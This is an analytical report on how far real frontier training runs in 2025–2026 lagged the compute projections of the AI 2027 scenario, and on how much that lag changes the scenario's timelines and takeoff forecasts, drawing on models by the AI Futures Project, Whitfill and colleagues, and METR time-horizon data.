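In its February 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project found compute mostly on pace, with the largest training run as the likely exception. It guessed that no company had clearly exceeded GPT-4.5's training compute, but whether that is right depends on the estimate used for GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4 took only 1.7 times as much, a difference well within the error of these estimates. If Epoch AI's benchmark estimate is right, then by the time OpenAI released GPT-4.5, xAI had already trained a model with seven times as much compute.

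The guess was soon out of date anyway. By Nesov's method, the Mythos version that Anthropic began using internally that month used about twice as much training compute as GPT-4.5. By September, Astra had also surpassed GPT-4.5's training compute, since it was the largest run in OpenAI's history.

Seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions that the team graded were about compute. To keep compute from dominating the result, the team averaged within each category and then across categories, which lowered the overall pace from a simple mean of 75% to around 65%. The team said that most of its uncertainty about AI timelines is about how capable a given amount of compute makes a model, and that it can measure capabilities directly.

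When the team next graded its predictions, in mid-2026, it removed old ones, including those about compute in late 2025. Their dates had passed, so they could no longer show whether progress was still on pace. The shortfall in the largest runs of late 2025 therefore does not affect the later grade. The team also left out its prediction for the leading Chinese company's compute because it had too little data.

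### A forecasting question on 10^27 FLOP

The RAND Forecasting Initiative is a forecasting platform run by RAND, an American research organisation. Its question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks for separate probabilities that an American and a non-American developer will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. In AI 2027, OpenBrain passes that mark two years before that deadline.

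The organisers use the developer's own compute figure if there is one. Otherwise they wait for Epoch AI's estimate, and they turn to other experts only if Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates. Models in any field count, and the publication date must be 31 May 2027 or earlier. If someone shows that a model released before the question opened in September 2025 had already passed the mark, the organisers will void the question.

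A model that meets the threshold probably exists. Because Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision, it would record Astra at more than 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI trained it with 8-bit numbers at the utilisation rates assumed above. Mythos would also qualify on Nesov's figures. These estimates are close to Kumar and Manning's median forecast of two such models by the end of 2026. But in September 2026, Epoch AI's largest published estimate was half the threshold, so the question could resolve as "No" even if several companies had trained large enough models.

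### Models that companies have not released

In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses its best models internally for months, so a comparison with released models could overstate the real lag. Anthropic also decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so much more capable than earlier models, and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic announced the model and published a long report on it, but had no obligation to publish the training compute. A company could also use a larger model without announcing it.

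Public statements and chip counts put some limits on how large a model OpenAI could have trained in secret. If Brockman's remark covered all of the company's runs, no unreleased OpenAI model from before September 2026 used more than 100,000 GPUs. A larger run could have started since, but the Abilene site reached a million H100-equivalents only in November. A run that used the whole site from that point would have reached about a million chip-months by early December, which is the size of Agent-0's pretraining. Training a model of Agent-2's size by then would have required several sites and most of OpenAI's fleet, and its customers would have noticed.

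Less information is available about the size of Anthropic's models, even though outside evaluators have examined unreleased ones. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found faster progress on a combined benchmark score than Anthropic had reported, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. The higher scores don't show that those models were larger, since better algorithms and more post-training also raise scores. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached conclusions.

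## How far the scenarios' conclusions depend on the size of training runs

By September 2026 the largest training runs were more than a year behind those in AI 2027. But in mid-2026 the AI Futures Project judged that overall AI progress had been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Both can be true because the scenario's reasoning depends on compute only to a limited extent. Its forecast of when AI will automate coding depends on compute, but its forecast of what happens afterwards assumes that training runs stop growing.

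### Compute in the timelines forecast

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends a trend in time horizons measured by METR. An AI system's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the system completes 80% of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic start from 15 minutes, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 in March 2025.

AI 2027's Timelines Forecast estimates that AI time horizons double every 4.5 months, and gives a 40–45% probability to accelerating growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. Lifland's main argument for acceleration is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. The table shows how much the forecast date depends on whether growth accelerates and on the horizon that a superhuman coder needs.

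| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Date if all doublings take 4.5 months | Date if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic's median) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 working years (Lifland's median) | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

These dates leave out the forecast's other adjustments. AI's help with research would make them earlier, for example, and the requirement that a superhuman coder be fast and cheap would make them later.

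Compute affects how long each doubling takes. On AXRP, Lifland explained that the team plots horizons against the logarithm of effective compute instead of the date because companies can't keep increasing their compute and research staff at the current rate. In the simulation, the monthly speed of progress is the average of a rate for algorithms and a rate for compute, and only the first rises as AI takes over more of the research. With this weighting, a company whose training compute fell a year behind while its algorithms stayed on schedule would lose about six months of progress. The choices in the table move the date by more than three and a half years.

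This fits Lifland's account of writing the scenario. He said the team could adjust the compute numbers afterwards without changing the story much, whereas moving the takeoff to 2028 or halving its speed would have meant a lot of rewriting.

Mistakes in modelling software progress have also mattered more than a lag in compute would. In 2025 the blogger titotal found that an error in the simulation made AI speed up research too early. If AI multiplied the pace of research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once a superhuman coder arrived, the multiplier halfway there should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, this error alone made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months too early. Fixing it and making other corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's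 settings. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

### A takeoff without larger training runs

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts with a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimates how long it takes to get from there to superintelligence. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long the company's human researchers would need without AI, assuming a fixed supply of chips and no training run larger than the one that produced the superhuman coder. They then estimate how much AI would speed up the work.

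| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed of algorithmic research (humans alone = 1) | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

The human-only times add up to 118 years, which AI shortens to about one. For example, if research speeds up steadily from 5 to 25 times the human-only rate during the first step, four years of human work take about five months. The published median for this step is slightly shorter, at 0.3 years, partly because Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. They are very uncertain about the later steps. Their 80% interval for the last step runs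 from 2.4 years to a million years of human work, and their interval for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

The forecast focuses on software because a company can use a better algorithm in its next model almost at once, while a better chip takes a long time to produce in large numbers. Leaving out new chips also makes the forecast somewhat cautious, since in Dean's projection the leading company's chip fleet roughly doubles during 2027.

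Compute still limits the takeoff, but mostly through chips used for purposes other than training runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would write and debug code about a hundred times as fast as people. Research as a whole would go only five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the team estimated such effects partly by asking AI researchers how much faster research would go with many AI assistants but no additional compute. Most answered "somewhat faster", and these modest gains compound in the forecast.

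The company also needs chips to run its AI researchers. Dean expects that by the end of 2027 it could run about a million copies of a superintelligent system, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of its compute. The number of copies depends on the company's total compute and the efficiency of its models, and only indirectly on the size of its largest training run.

Run size matters in one case that Kokotajlo and Lifland consider. They give a 30% chance that training a superhuman researcher would take more compute than training the superhuman coder did. Since the forecast allows no larger run, better algorithms would have to make up the difference, which they think would take humans 2 to 15 years. A company that could train a bigger model would save some of that time.

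### The case that algorithms need compute too

A takeoff with fixed compute is possible only if algorithms can keep improving without it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set out a model in which they can't. It starts from the assumption that a model's time horizon Y depends only on its effective compute, written as training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A:

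Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve as researchers run experiments. Following a standard economic model of how ideas are produced, Whitfill and colleagues write

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If E keeps growing at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The model then assumes that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, so both grow at the same rate. This gives

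growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same.

Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at roughly constant rates for years. In this model, that is possible only if ε is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons.

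Whitfill and colleagues built the compute series by estimating OpenAI's research spending from 2018 to 2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They converted dollars to FLOP with some guesswork about chips, prices and utilisation. They then tested whether ε is constant using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members have nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the groups, or 95% after a correction for models trained on too little or too much text for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

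The test is fairly weak. It covers only two model families, and the gains seem to shrink a little for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues estimated Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's on METR's tasks with less care than METR usually takes. They call the results consistent with the theory but not decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. This slowdown delays the date when AI completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because that level is harder to reach and more of the remaining progress falls in the years of slow growth. If the shrinking gains for large models are real, the delays are longer still, and week-long tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

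These delays depend on an assumption that rules out the takeoff in AI 2027. In the model, only compute improves algorithms, so adding researchers, whether people or AI systems, has no effect. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, and that their forecast would hold only until such an explosion began. The model is therefore not evidence against one.

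An appendix adds human researchers to the equation, weighting labour at about two-thirds and compute at about one-third, based on an estimate for OpenAI. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

Suppose that, in the extended model, AI agents replace the human researchers, and their number grows in step with algorithmic efficiency because better algorithms let the same chips run more agents. With the appendix's estimates, a tenfold gain in efficiency provides ten times the labour, which in the long run supports a further gain of only about 4.3-fold. Each gain is smaller than the one before, so progress slows down unless the company adds chips. For an explosion, the agents would also have to become better researchers.

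### How the authors now model a compute slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which replaced both AI 2027 forecasts in December 2025, takes a position between the two. Software still accounts for most of the progress in most of its simulations. But experiments now need compute, and growth in compute and staff slows as companies reach limits on chips, money, energy and hiring. Epoch AI points out that growth in training compute could also slow because training runs may approach their maximum useful length around 2027. Longer runs have contributed about a third of that growth since 2018. Developers could make up for this by using more chips.

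With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old time-horizon method, in the version where each doubling is shorter than the last, predicted January 2027. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to four changes:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | About 2 years |
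| New estimates for the growth of time horizons and related settings | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to research | About 1 year |

Two of the five years thus come from changes that involve compute. The size of the largest training run is only one of those changes, which also include compute for experiments and the number of researchers.

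The new model also gives compute a larger role in the takeoff. Lifland and his colleagues expect a fast takeoff would come mainly from better research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Faster coding alone runs into the limit on experiments. Lifland recalled on AXRP that, in the model, unlimited coding labour would speed up software research only about 15-fold. Better taste makes every experiment more valuable, so it works like extra compute.

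Improvements in the AI's research taste start an explosion if each tenfold improvement in software raises the AI's research output by a larger factor than it raises the research needed for the next tenfold improvement. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before. In AI 2027's model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the newer model's median case, each takes 20% longer if only taste improves. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. In the 62% where they don't get faster, the AI company needs more compute or further gains from coding to keep up the pace, and in some of those the explosion stops until more compute arrives.

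Compute matters most if automation comes late. If a company automates coding by 2028, a slowdown in chip supply will have had little time to take effect. If automation takes longer, growth in compute and staff falls sharply during the 2030s, which spreads the later part of the forecast over many years. This is one reason why, in December 2025, Lifland's median for an automated coder was 2032 but his 90th percentile was 2085. An automated coder is a weaker milestone than a superhuman coder, since it only has to replace a company's human programmers.

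Kokotajlo expects takeoff to be faster the later AI automates research, because companies will have accumulated more chips by then. This effect depends on their total stock of chips, not on the size of the largest training run.

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project added the training of the leading model to its simulation. Earlier versions ignored the time a company needs to train a new model with its better algorithms. Including that time makes the takeoff somewhat slower and makes a very fast takeoff less likely. Larger runs do not reduce this delay if they also take longer.

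The change also lets the team estimate the effects of policies that limit the compute available for AI development, a subject of its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*. While working on the scenario, Lifland described it as partly prescriptive. It shows the American government acting as the team hopes it will, with international coordination on AI. Compute in such a world depends on political decisions as well as trends in chip supply, so *AI 2040* is not a revision of *AI 2027*'s compute projection.

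### Why the authors changed their timelines

The December 2025 model moved the team's forecasts later, and the updates since then have moved them earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were faster growth in time horizons and the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he reduced the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one. The update listed no reasons related to training compute, although the largest training runs were already well behind the scenario.

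By mid-2026 the team preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of a company's software engineers. In a simplified version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Starting from mid-2026, the calculation gives a date in spring 2028. It doesn't include compute, though the full model corrects for changes in compute growth. The weak point is the current value of uplift, for which the available evidence ranges from about 1.04 in a METR study to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's employees.

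The AI Futures Project also wrote that the idea of a single training-compute number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The team now reports results mainly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It assumes each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points.

Replying to readers on the AI Futures Project's blog about the December model, Kokotajlo wrote that AI 2027's sequence of events was still basically right but would probably take about two years longer.

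### Faster progress than the runs would suggest

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When the team allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, those dates moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, a delay of six months to a year.

The mid-2026 grade was higher, at 70–90%, but it left out the compute predictions for late 2025. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's largest training run grew at only 36–65% of the scenario's pace, measured in orders of magnitude.

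METR's latest measurements give a more direct view of abilities. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At 50% reliability, the best public model's horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, although METR used new and harder tasks for the later figure.

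These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Whitfill and colleagues' model. If OpenAI's compute for experiments had stayed on the 4.6-fold yearly trend while its largest run grew as slowly as it did, the model implies that horizons would have lengthened 15–32% more slowly than before. The doubling time would have risen from seven months to between eight and ten, but it actually fell by half.

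The results also fall short of AI 2027's forecast. The AI 2027 team calculated that a typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 would reach a time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR's 27-hour figure is for 50% reliability, and horizons at 80% are shorter. At the current doubling time, public models are therefore more than half a year behind that path, though companies may have better unreleased models.

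This evidence may mean that the size of training runs matters less than most forecasters assumed. Companies have improved their models by expanding reinforcement learning, finding better algorithms and running more experiments. If so, AI 2027 projected the wrong kind of growth in compute, but its conclusions depended only on growth in total research compute, which has lagged by months rather than by more than a year.

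The other reading is that recent progress came from a source that will soon run out, while the gains from larger runs are still to come. In December 2025 Kokotajlo suggested that horizons had started growing faster because companies began scaling up reinforcement learning in 2024, and that they can't keep scaling it up at the same pace once it takes up most of the training budget. He therefore thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. METR's November figure shows no sign of one yet.

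Larger pretraining runs could replace some of that lost growth. The third forecaster on the AI Futures Project's team mentioned a rumoured "pretraining overhang" in mid-2026 that might produce progress faster than the trend. The term seems to mean that developers have fallen behind on pretraining and could catch up quickly. OpenAI's plan to bring 400,000 GPUs online fits this reading, since its run for Astra used a little over 100,000.

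Astra used a third to a seventh of Agent-1's training compute. Based on Whitfill and colleagues' slope, closing that gap with the same algorithms would make its time horizon roughly 1.6 to 2.4 times as long. That is equivalent to three to five months of progress at METR's current doubling time, or five to nine months at the old one. Using four times as many GPUs for the same length of time would be equivalent to a little over three months of progress at the current pace.

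These estimates may be too low. The slope comes from models no larger than Llama 3.1 405B, a size OpenAI and its rivals have long since passed, and from families trained with little of the reinforcement learning now used for leading models. A larger pretrained model may also gain more from reinforcement learning than a smaller one, and a slope fitted to those older families would miss this. If the first models trained on several hundred thousand Blackwell chips raise time horizons by much more than a factor of two beyond the trend, the second reading will look more plausible.
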